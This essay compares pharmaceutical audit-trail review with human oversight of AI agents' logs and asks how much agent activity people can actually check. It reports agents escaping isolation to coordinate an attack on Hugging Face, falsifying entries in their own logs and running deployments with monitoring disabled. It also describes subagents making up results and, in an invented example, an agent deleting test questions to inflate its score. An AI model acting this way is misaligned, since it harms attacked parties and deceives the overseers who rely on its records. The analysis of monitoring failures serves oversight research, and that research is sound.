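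FDA may have seen this gap. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes remarks by Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, as reported by the trade publication Inside Health Policy. Davis said that an "expert" from the quality unit must review and clear any AI output before anyone acts on it, and that FDA will treat over-reliance on AI as a violation. His remarks don't bind anyone, though a firm would be unwise to ignore them.

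### How much review is enough?

The National Law Review article, from Boiani's law firm, asks how much review FDA requires. One possible standard would let a company review less as it shows that the tool is more reliable. The article argues that this could encourage better tools. Without clear guidance, people in quality units have little reason to review less, since FDA could hold them responsible for any problem that goes undetected.

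For audit trails, the amount of human review depends on what counts as an output. Suppose an AI tool goes through 10,000 entries and flags 100. If only the flags are outputs, a person can check them in about a day. But the tool has also in effect classified the other 9,900 entries as needing no attention. If a person has to check those classifications too, they must read the whole trail, and the tool saves no work.

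In 2015, MHRA accepted validated exception reports, which also leave most entries unread. A firm can explain exactly why rule B passed over an entry and can test the rule at its boundary, which it usually can't do for a language model. That seems a fair reason to ask for more checking of AI tools, but it doesn't justify checking "any output".

Vernessa Pollard of the law firm DLA Piper told BioSpace that FDA expects firms to validate software and algorithms for each GMP use and to keep a person involved. She expects FDA guidance on AI in GMP within one to two years. The National Law Review article suggests that FDA might assess tools itself under a voluntary programme, as it already does for some tools used in drug development. Manufacturers would then not each have to validate the same product.

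### Europe's draft Annex 22

PIC/S and the inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025. It covers machine-learning models in "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It doesn't cover rules like A, B and C, because a person programs them explicitly.

The draft applies only to models that are both static, meaning they don't keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI and LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Firms may use them elsewhere if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

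The draft doesn't say whether audit trail review is critical. A tool that decides which entries anyone reads before a batch goes on sale presumably has a direct impact on data integrity, which would rule out LLMs. A firm could reply that the tool only sorts the entries and a person makes the decision, but that argument weakens as the person reads less of the trail.

For the models it allows, the draft lets a firm test them less if a person makes the final decision. The firm should then describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". It should also keep records of the reviews, and may have to check every output. Bhandari thinks doing this is harder than testing the model, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

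Another clause sets the acceptance standard that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The draft notes that the firm therefore has to know how well that process performs, which for audit trail review means knowing the human reviewers' hit rate. Drapeau (2026) says in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human processes they automate. The clause creates a slightly perverse incentive, because it doesn't require a firm to measure its reviewers if it never replaces them with a model.

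### The case against a ban, and what EMA did next

The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes from a February 2026 meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). Industry associations at the meeting asked for more flexibility, including permission to use LLMs in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supports them.

The draft excludes LLMs because they may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Drapeau objects that the drug industry already works with processes that vary, such as biological assays, and with people, who vary a great deal. Firms manage this variation by setting limits, training and monitoring people, and making a named person accountable. Drapeau argues that they could do something similar for a model.

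Bhandari's case also counts against using determinism as the test. In his account, the classifier appears to have been wrong about the packaging site in the same way every time, so a ban on variable outputs wouldn't have prevented the error.

However, Drapeau also explains why the draft's other controls fit LLMs badly, and this makes a fairly good case for caution:

- The firm must show that nobody used the test data in training. It can't show this for a model that a vendor trained on a vast collection of text that the firm has no way to inspect.
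- The firm should record which features led to a decision. An LLM that explains its answer is producing more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer.
- A model should mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is low. An LLM can assign high probability to a fluent sentence that is false.
- The firm must control changes to the model, but a vendor may change it on its own schedule.

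The combination of these problems makes LLMs hard to approve. A variable assay run on the laboratory's own instrument has none of them.

Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors group, said in a May 2026 interview (Bioprocess Online, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*) that the drafters would decide whether the text could move from the deterministic test to one based on a model's impact and on how firms can reduce the risk. EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July. According to the event's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails (automatic checks placed around a model) can stop fabricated data, how much human oversight a firm still needs once it has them, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

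The first day of EMA's Annex 22 workshop was open, and the second was a closed session for the drafting group. *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations as leaders of all six topics. These speakers know the factories, but many of the associations' members would like the restriction lifted, so the drafters had reason to ask for data as well as opinions.

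EMA said it expected a report from the workshop. Drapeau found no final annex in the EU's GMP guide as of 11 August, and Bhandari still called it a consultation draft in a later column. Under their work plan, the inspectors aim to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. The exclusion is the published position for now, but Drapeau suspects that regulators are open to reconsidering it because they spent two days on guardrails for the technology. He says this is his own reading.

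### Testing an AI system that reads audit trails

Draft Annex 22 mentions audit trails only as a way to protect test data, but it implies a demanding test for any model that reads them. The Purolea letter doesn't mention audit trails at all.

The firm would need enough faulty records to measure the model's hit rate. If the true rate is around 90% and the firm wants to know it to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, the number of faults is about

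1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

With 10 real faults a year, the invented laboratory would need nearly 14 years to collect 138, even if somebody found them all. It would have to plant faults in copies of old runs, as it would to test human reviewers. The draft also says the test data should include each relevant subgroup in sufficient numbers. If moved baselines and altered weights are separate subgroups, the laboratory would need 138 of each. The draft discourages firms from generating test data with AI, which would be the easy way to get them. The people who develop the model must never have had access to the test set.

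The test also needs thousands of sound records, to show how many pointless queries the tool would send to analysts.

The firm would then give the same records to its human reviewers, since the model has to do at least as well as they do. If the reviewers find 30% of the planted faults, a model that finds 60% passes this clause even though it misses 40%. The clause sets only a minimum, so a model that passes may still not be good enough.

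Testing the model alone isn't sufficient if a person clears its flags. If the model flags a share *m* of the faults and the person recognises a share *h* of those as real, the laboratory acts on

*m* × *h*

of them. With 90% and 70%, that is 63%. Drapeau suggests borrowing a test from the manufacture of sterile medicines, in which operators run the whole process with a liquid that feeds microbes in place of the medicine. If anything grows, the run fails, and it doesn't matter whether the room or an operator was at fault. For AI, he would test whether a specific person, using a specific version of a system for a specific task, can catch particular failures under realistic time pressure. His examples include a made-up reference and a fact that the model has altered.

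The PIC/S text of the draft Annex 11 suggests evaluating computer security training with simulated tests, which in practice would probably mean sending staff a fake phishing email. Its section on audit trails doesn't suggest similar tests for reviewers.

Under Drapeau's scheme, a reviewer qualifies by catching enough planted faults with one version of a tool. If the vendor makes a material update, the firm has to reassess that qualification, which it can do only if the vendor tells it about the update.

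## How many records does AI-run research produce, and who reads them?

An audit trail records what people did with a laboratory's software. When an AI agent does the research, its log becomes the main evidence of how it got a result. These logs are much longer and less orderly than audit trails.

### What an agent log contains

An agent works in a loop. The language model generates text, usually including its reasoning, and specifies an action such as running a program or opening a web page. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the output to the model's input, and the loop repeats. The log of one run, often called a transcript, records all of this in order, starting with the agent's instructions.

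In this invented extract, an agent is testing whether a new training method beats an old one. The model trained with the old method answered 360 of 500 test questions correctly, or 72.0%.

| Step | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Tool call and output | Scores the new method on 500 questions: 356 correct, 71.2% |
| 42 | Reasoning | Some of the failed questions look badly formatted and may be unfair |
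| 43 | Tool call and output | Deletes 12 questions and scores again: 356 of 488 correct, 73.0% |
| 44 | Tool call | Writes in the paper that the new method wins, 73.0% to 72.0% |

The agent deleted 12 questions that the new method had failed and did not recalculate the old method's score. If the old method had also failed those 12, its score on the remaining 488 questions would be 360 ÷ 488 = 73.8%, which is higher than the new method's. As with Berg's tablets, the finished document contains only the better number, and the deletion might still have been reasonable. A reader has to look at the 12 questions to find out.

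An audit trail would show the old and new values in one entry. Here they are two steps apart, and in a real log hundreds of lines of program output might separate them. Berg's reason was "Baseline corrected", but an agent may write several paragraphs about why the questions were unfair. This gives the reader more to check and more to be persuaded by. As Drapeau pointed out about language models in drug factories, such an explanation may not describe how the model reached its decision.

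Agent logs can also lack things that audit-trail rules take for granted. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, describes the records that outside investigators received.

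The transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions. The investigators reconstructed those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and in over 7% of transcripts the agents had deliberately falsified some entries about their own actions. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out falsifications that were harder to detect. In 1997, FDA required that a computer write the audit trail outside the operator's control, and these agents had partly got around the equivalent safeguard.

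### Steps per day and hours per reader

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the number of agents at work at once on one of its internal platforms at about 30,000. That figure doesn't tell us how long their logs are, so the next step needs a guess. If each agent takes one step a minute, day and night, the platform records

30,000 × 60 × 24 = 43.2 million steps a day

At three seconds a step, the reading speed assumed earlier for the invented laboratory, one day's steps would take 36,000 hours to read, or a full eight-hour day for 4,500 people. The true figure could be a tenth of that, because agents running at the same time may not run all day and many steps are trivial. Anthropic would then need 450 full-time readers.

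Published figures cover what agents and programmers produce, but not the logs behind it. GitHub, where most programmers store their code, counts commits, or saved sets of changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the 2025 total at roughly one billion and the rate by mid-2026 at 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. The article doesn't separate people's commits from agents' in that total. It also reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

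### What happened to review when output doubled

The most detailed study of reviewers under this kind of pressure is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program. A colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the main code, so the process is fairly similar to second-person review.

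At one company, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also grew, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while roughly half were approved without a comment in both periods. Because the total tripled, these percentages don't show how the number of pull requests in each group changed. The table gives those numbers for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period and the corresponding 310 in the later one.

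| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Didn't review it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Each person seems to have had a more or less fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work went into approvals. Neither an approval without comment nor a signature on an audit trail review proves whether anyone read the material.

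The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. This shortened the queue overall but didn't make human review faster. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was about 73 hours in 2026.

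Review thinned because there were more changes of every kind. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found no sign that reviewers were especially lenient with AI's code. AI-labelled changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging or closing.

To see whether the code got worse, the researchers measured the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid. It stayed flat or fell slightly. They also checked whether authors repaired AI-labelled changes more often. Within seven days, the same author opened a bug fix in the same place 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so these authors were mostly just busier. The researchers take this only as evidence against a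 sudden drop in quality. Developers revert a change only after someone notices that it is bad, so the number of reverted changes, like the number of corrections that clinical trial monitors made, depends on both the number of faults and the chance of spotting them. Here, the chance of spotting them may have fallen.

The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and it didn't assign the tools at random. Public code shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research and development projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI were formally reviewed by somebody other than the author. The rate for those with a trace of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor,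 which suggests that it came from a minority of very productive people.

"Fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, are probably the group to watch. Their review rate fell below 30%. The rate for the same category was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents of this kind were in use, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Some developers evidently got little review before they had agents, and they now produce more.

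### Judging the paper and reading the log

A reviewer can approve an agent's pull request without opening the agent's log. People can likewise judge AI-run research without reading the logs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had one group of people judge the research product and another read the logs, so we can compare what each group found.

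In one test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent got six days and $3,000 of computing credit, plus money for experiments, and wrote a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers on a conference referee's form, which asks about quality, clarity, significance and originality. They rejected both, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

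These referees checked whether the agent had chosen sensible data, whether its conclusions followed, whether the work was new, and whether the text was understandable. One objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. The other thought the agent had picked its main test cases by hand, without a principle for choosing them.

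The project team separately reviewed the logs, including the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, partly with AI's help. They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. They did find five cases in which a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent had been told to double-check its helpers and caught all five, so no referee could have found them in the finished papers.

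The logs also showed why the papers were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. A reviewer searching for falsified data would not see this as a fault. Only an expert would recognize that five hours was too little, and the expert was reading the paper instead of the logs.

Each kind of reading missed things the other could find. The FDA wants a person to clear whatever an AI agent writes for drug manufacturing, but someone who clears only the finished document is doing only the part of the review that the referees did.

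According to Kirgis and colleagues, grading an agent's research needs experts on the exact question and days of their time, which is why they studied only two papers. If an agent works for six days and a referee needs several days to judge the result, the review takes almost as long as the research. A laboratory that ran ten such agents would need several full-time referees, all experts on the questions the agents were studying.

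The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, that subagent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts, and Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the subagent was doing that. In the terms used for laboratory reviewers, the experiment gives some idea of the subagent's hit rate but none of its false alarm rate. The AI reviewers also buried the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

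Software is already better at rerunning a study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less solved the test fifteen months later. An agent could check another agent's arithmetic at low cost. But rerunning the invented log above would confirm that 356 of 488 is 73.0% without examining the 12 deleted questions.

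The experts' verdicts should also be read with some caution, because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team that read the logs included people known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, and the team admits that it may have noticed the failures it expected. It published the reviews, and the logs for the study whose original paper is now public, so that others can check.

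### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

After the Hugging Face attack, investigators had to read logs they hadn't planned to read. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't aware of what its agents were doing. OpenAI later asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

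The records came in two sets. The first was a copy of the file storage where the agents had left their messages. It held about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million had names beginning with the letters the agents used to mark a message. Most of those were fragments of larger files, and after software reassembled them, over 70,000 distinct messages and files remained. The second set was about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word.

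We can estimate the reading time by assuming one million tokens per transcript, which is probably too low, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

1. One million tokens is about 750,000 words.
2. Reading them takes 750,000 ÷ 250 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours.
3. All 1,300 transcripts take 65,000 hours, which is more than 32 working years of 2,000 hours.

Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, enough to read about 0.3% of the total. OpenAI eventually let the investigators' software process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a language model could in principle process all 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes.

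Software did most of the reading. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and these often directed other agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to read, and people tried to spot-check the rest. The software used about $400,000 of computing credit, roughly $300 per transcript. It also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page. The investigators found those pages hard to understand and often badly prioritised, and they admit that they had to defer to the software to a substantial extent.

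The human investigators contributed most by asking whether the records were complete. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they noted the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To test the larger set, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

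This resembles counting tablets issued against tablets tested, and it worked because the agents' messages survived outside their logs.

The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI supplied the records and could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR took no payment apart from the computing credit and stands by its conclusions, but it says that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders affected some choices in drafting and redaction. A milder version of this problem occurs in laboratories when a reviewer works for the manager who needs the batch released.

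### Software that searches logs

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, were built for this kind of work. Both let a researcher ask a question about a large collection of transcripts, such as "did the agent remove test data after seeing a score?" A language model reads the transcripts and returns the passages that seem to answer it.

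A plain text search takes less computing than a language model and is more predictable. For its second selection of transcripts, OpenAI searched for the text of the message board's location and found every stored transcript from the period that contained it. But some agents also passed information through other channels, which such a search doesn't cover. A language model could find these too because it can search by meaning, but it makes mistakes that a text search doesn't.

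METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an early use of AI review, which detected many cases of cheating by reading the written reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. The number of cases detected doesn't show what share of the cheating the review caught.

The Hugging Face investigation gives a better idea of how such software fails:

- One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
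- Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A program that sorted messages by purpose was so unreliable at separating two kinds of cheating that the investigators merged them into one category.
- An agent summarised a case in which one of the attackers had submitted harmful code under an innocent description, and failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, thought the first had perhaps made it sound too serious, because other attackers had approved the action.

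The last of these worries me most because the second check made the result worse. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. A log full of fluent explanations probably primes its reader, just as the first nurse in a hospital double-check can prime the second.

The model that read the records also wasn't independent, because about 5% of the agents in the incident were running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no case of it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have caught one. In principle, they could have used a different company's model for part of the work, but OpenAI would have had to allow its confidential transcripts to be shared outside the company.

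They believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the software's errors. They also say that without the software, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. I think both statements are right, and that both apply to anyone who has to check agents at this scale.

Measuring the accuracy of a log-reading tool is itself expensive, because to find its misses somebody has to know what is in the transcripts that it passed over. Reading 100 transcripts of a million tokens each would take

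100 × 50 = 5,000 hours

or two and a half working years, and the result would apply to one question asked of one kind of log. Shorter logs make this much cheaper, so a tool is likely to have its accuracy tested on short logs and then be used on long ones. A user should ask how long the test transcripts were before trusting a published figure.

In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of software developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Most still decided for themselves what to read, since only 25% used AI to choose which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13% to choose between pull requests. The researchers found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulties caused by the volume of AI output. Some of their interviews suggest that people turn to AI reviewers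 because they are already overwhelmed.

### When somebody finally reads

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, between one and three months later.

There could have been at least two records of what happened: the agent's log and, if the portal kept one, its access log. The agent's log would normally contain the request to the portal and the reply. The access log would show a visit from outside but might not identify the visitor as an AI agent. We can't tell from the delay whether anyone looked at either log in the meantime. The delay would be the same if nobody opened them, if software scanned them for the wrong thing, or if a person read the entry and thought it harmless.

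If a firm reviews its logs every *T* days and the review catches everything, an event waits *T* ÷ 2 days on average and never more than *T*. Weekly review would bring the average wait to three and a half days. If each review has only a hit rate *h*, and the firm searches the old logs again every time, the average wait becomes

*T* × (1 ÷ *h* − ½)

With weekly review and a hit rate of 10%, the formula gives a wait of about 66 days. A wait of one to three months is therefore equally consistent with a company that doesn't read its logs and one that reads them every week but misses nine in ten such events. The formula understates the wait for a firm that scans each log only once, because that firm has no second chance to catch the event.

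The Hugging Face attack moved too fast for weekly log review. The agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of setting up the board on 8 July, began the attack on 11 July, and had mostly stopped using the board by the end of 13 July. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. In a drug laboratory, a batch stays in the warehouse until someone has signed for it, so the review must be finished before release. Nothing holds back an agent's actions on the outside world until someone has reviewed them, and even a perfect reading of its log a week later can only establish what it did.

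## What does the laboratory experience predict for people checking AI-run research?

A company that runs research agents has the same choices as a laboratory with too many audit trails. Its staff can read every record, read what software picks out, or read a random sample. The invented example below shows what each choice would require. The predictions after it are based on what people in laboratories have done after making such a choice.

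### Three ways to read 30,000 runs

Suppose a company's agents complete 30,000 runs a day, each run has 100 steps, and a person reads a step in three seconds. All of these figures are assumptions. Reading everything takes

30,000 × 100 × 3 seconds = 9,000,000 seconds = 2,500 hours a day

or about 310 people working eight hours each.

The real load at a large AI company is much heavier. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, tried to work out how much agent activity people see. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, they use Anthropic's published figures to estimate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, several hundred times as many as in the example.

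A filter that passes 1% of the runs leaves 300 of them, which take 25 hours to read, or about a day's work for three people. This saving depends on the filter passing whole runs. If it passed 1% of the steps instead, scattered over thousands of runs, people would have to judge 30,000 steps out of context. At five minutes for each closer look, the figure assumed earlier for the laboratory, that would take 2,500 hours, as long as reading everything.

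Reading 300 runs at random also takes 25 hours. If readers notice 70% of the faults in front of them, which is another assumption, they have an 88% chance of noticing a fault that is present in 1% of runs. But if the fault is in one single run, the chance is

(300 ÷ 30,000) × 0.7 = 0.7%

With one such run every day, the readers would notice one about every 143 days.

The table shows the chance of noticing a fault in a single run. One calculation assumes a filter that catches 80% of faulty runs, and the other uses 13.6%, the hit rate from a test described below.

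| What people read | Hours a day | If readers notice 70% | If readers notice 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,500 | 70% | 13.6% |
| 300 runs chosen by the filter | 25 | 56% | 11% |
| 300 runs at random | 25 | 0.7% | 0.14% |

Three attentive people behind a decent filter would do far better than 310 inattentive ones. With the lower hit rate, the chance that reviewers of the random sample notice the fault present in 1% of runs also drops from 88% to 34%.

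### Reading everything turns into signing

If a company requires a person to approve everything its agents do, reviewers will probably keep approving on time but catch fewer of the faults. This prediction would be wrong if reviewers caught as many planted faults after a heavy week as after a light one, and took longer over longer logs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for nearly the same signs of trouble: review times that drop while the approval rate holds, or that don't rise as the agent's work gets more complex.

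Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and in manual mode it asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt replaced the real command with a clearly dangerous one, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

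The drop fits the prediction, although testers who reached fifty prompts may have been hastier than the others anyway. The 17% is harder to explain by fatigue, because it means that most of these reviewers weren't reading properly even at the start. They also worked in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had little to lose. And the result favours automatic approval, which Anthropic was about to make the default.

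Real users seem to behave similarly, judging by their clicks. According to Anthropic, they approve 97% of the prompts, and 62% have at some point told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or bypassed all its permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 user reports it examined. In 80 of them, people had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a file called setup.py allows any code inside that file to run.

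The evidence from code review covers a longer period. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Comments on the code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

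Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, but they concede that the agents received updates during those months and that the study had no measure of code quality. Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Two of their checks support different explanations. Approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell, as one would expect if the agents had improved and the reviewers hadn't become lenient in general. But a person's approvals followed the number of agent changes they had already reviewed much more closely than they followed the date. Improvements in the agents would have more trouble explaining that, since an update reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day.

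A finding in Anthropic's data, as summarized by CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, doesn't fit the prediction. New users of Claude Code let it approve everything in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, yet the experienced users interrupted it more often. They may have stopped reading every step so they could watch for trouble. A test of the prediction has to count the faults people catch, because approvals could rise whether or not it is right.

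If people do tire, asking them to review more can make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention drops with every request, and the modeled system is safest when its guard refers only some of the risky actions to that person. The model assumes fatigue, so it can't show that real reviewers tire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that overseers can be fatigued long before anything visibly fails.

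### A gate should outlast a schedule

People are likely to keep up a review that must happen before something else can go ahead, such as publishing a result, for longer than a monthly reading that nobody is waiting for. This is because someone downstream notices when the required review is missing. A company could test this by running both kinds for a year with the same staff and planting faults in both. The prediction would fail if the monthly readings still took place and caught as large a share of the planted faults as the required reviews did.

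Laboratories offer less evidence than one might expect that review works better when it is tied to a decision than when it is scheduled. FDA and the draft Annex 11 tie audit trail review to batch release, but a regulator's preference doesn't show that the arrangement works, and Ava released batches with no procedure for reading the trails. At the company with 802 developers, review came before merging, but it still didn't keep up as output grew. The company had no scheduled review to compare this with.

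In Anthropic's data, users reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. People apparently engage when one answer determines the next hour of work. But users may also reject a sound plan because they want something else.

The prediction seems fairly safe if "outlast" means that the review still takes place. It is less certain that the reviewer will still catch problems, because when work can't proceed without a review, the colleagues waiting for it want it approved.

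Review after the fact has a further drawback with agents, because they can keep working until someone stops them. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes later, which is very fast by laboratory standards. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours later. An agent taking one step a minute could take another 150 steps in that time.

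### Filters hand people the false alarms

Most runs a filter flags will be sound, as with the laboratory reviewer's 208 queries, and checking those sound runs will take up most of the reviewers' time. If one run in a thousand in the example is faulty, there are 30 faulty runs a day. A filter that flags 300 runs a day and catches 80% of the faulty ones gives people 24 real faults and 276 false alarms. To disprove this prediction, a company would have to show both that most of the runs its filter flagged were faulty and that the filter missed few planted faults, because either is easy to achieve without the other.

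Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that software at Anthropic checks transcripts after the event and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to people. Reading all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours a week, or more than 200 full-time readers. Further layers of software sort them instead.

So the prediction is wrong about who sorts the flags. People at Anthropic aren't overwhelmed by false alarms, because software dismisses some 99,950 flags a week without sending them to a person. The quality of the review now depends on those dismissals, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the steps in which software summarises the flags and people review the result.

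A company could check the dismissals by having people read a random 300 of them. If the readers found no real faults, and would have recognised any that were there, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissals were mistakes. There could still be almost 1,000 mistakes a week.

The small number of readers also limits what the company can do in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags needing human attention, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week. Reviewers would presumably hurry, which brings back the problem of approving flags without reading them.

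### Missing work stays invisible

In the laboratory, an injection on an unconnected instrument left no record in the audit trail. Agent logs have one advantage over audit trails, because they record even the unreported attempts an agent makes through its normal tools. If an agent tries twenty variants of a method and reports only the best, a reader can find the other nineteen by comparing the log with the paper.

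The record may still omit something, either because the agent never ran a necessary comparison or because it acted where no log was running. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used platform and that OpenAI claims to monitor "most" of its deployments. OpenAI's agents have also launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

One could test the prediction with copies of 100 finished logs. The experimenter deletes all trace of one necessary experiment from each of 50 logs, changes one number in each of the other 50, and gives all 100 to reviewers. If reviewers notice the gaps as often as the changed numbers, omissions aren't especially hard to notice. The reviewers shouldn't know that deletions are possible, or they will look for them.

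Companies also have a good way to detect some omissions. Experiments use computing time, which the computer cluster meters separately from the agent's log. If the cluster recorded 1,000 processor hours and the logged runs account for 940, somebody should ask about the other 60. Like counting tablets issued against tablets tested, this check can reveal hidden work but not skipped work.

### Nobody will know the hit rate without testing it

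Like most laboratories, AI companies probably don't know what share of faults their reviewers catch, and won't until they plant some and count how many are found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics partly because existing data don't show whether human oversight is keeping pace with automated research.

So far the prediction has held for safety staff. Apollo has planted faults in real agent logs to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring software. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what that software flags, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. The 1,053 testers did a different job. They approved an agent's commands one at a time rather than investigating flags, and their hit rate is known only because somebody had planted the commands they were supposed to catch.

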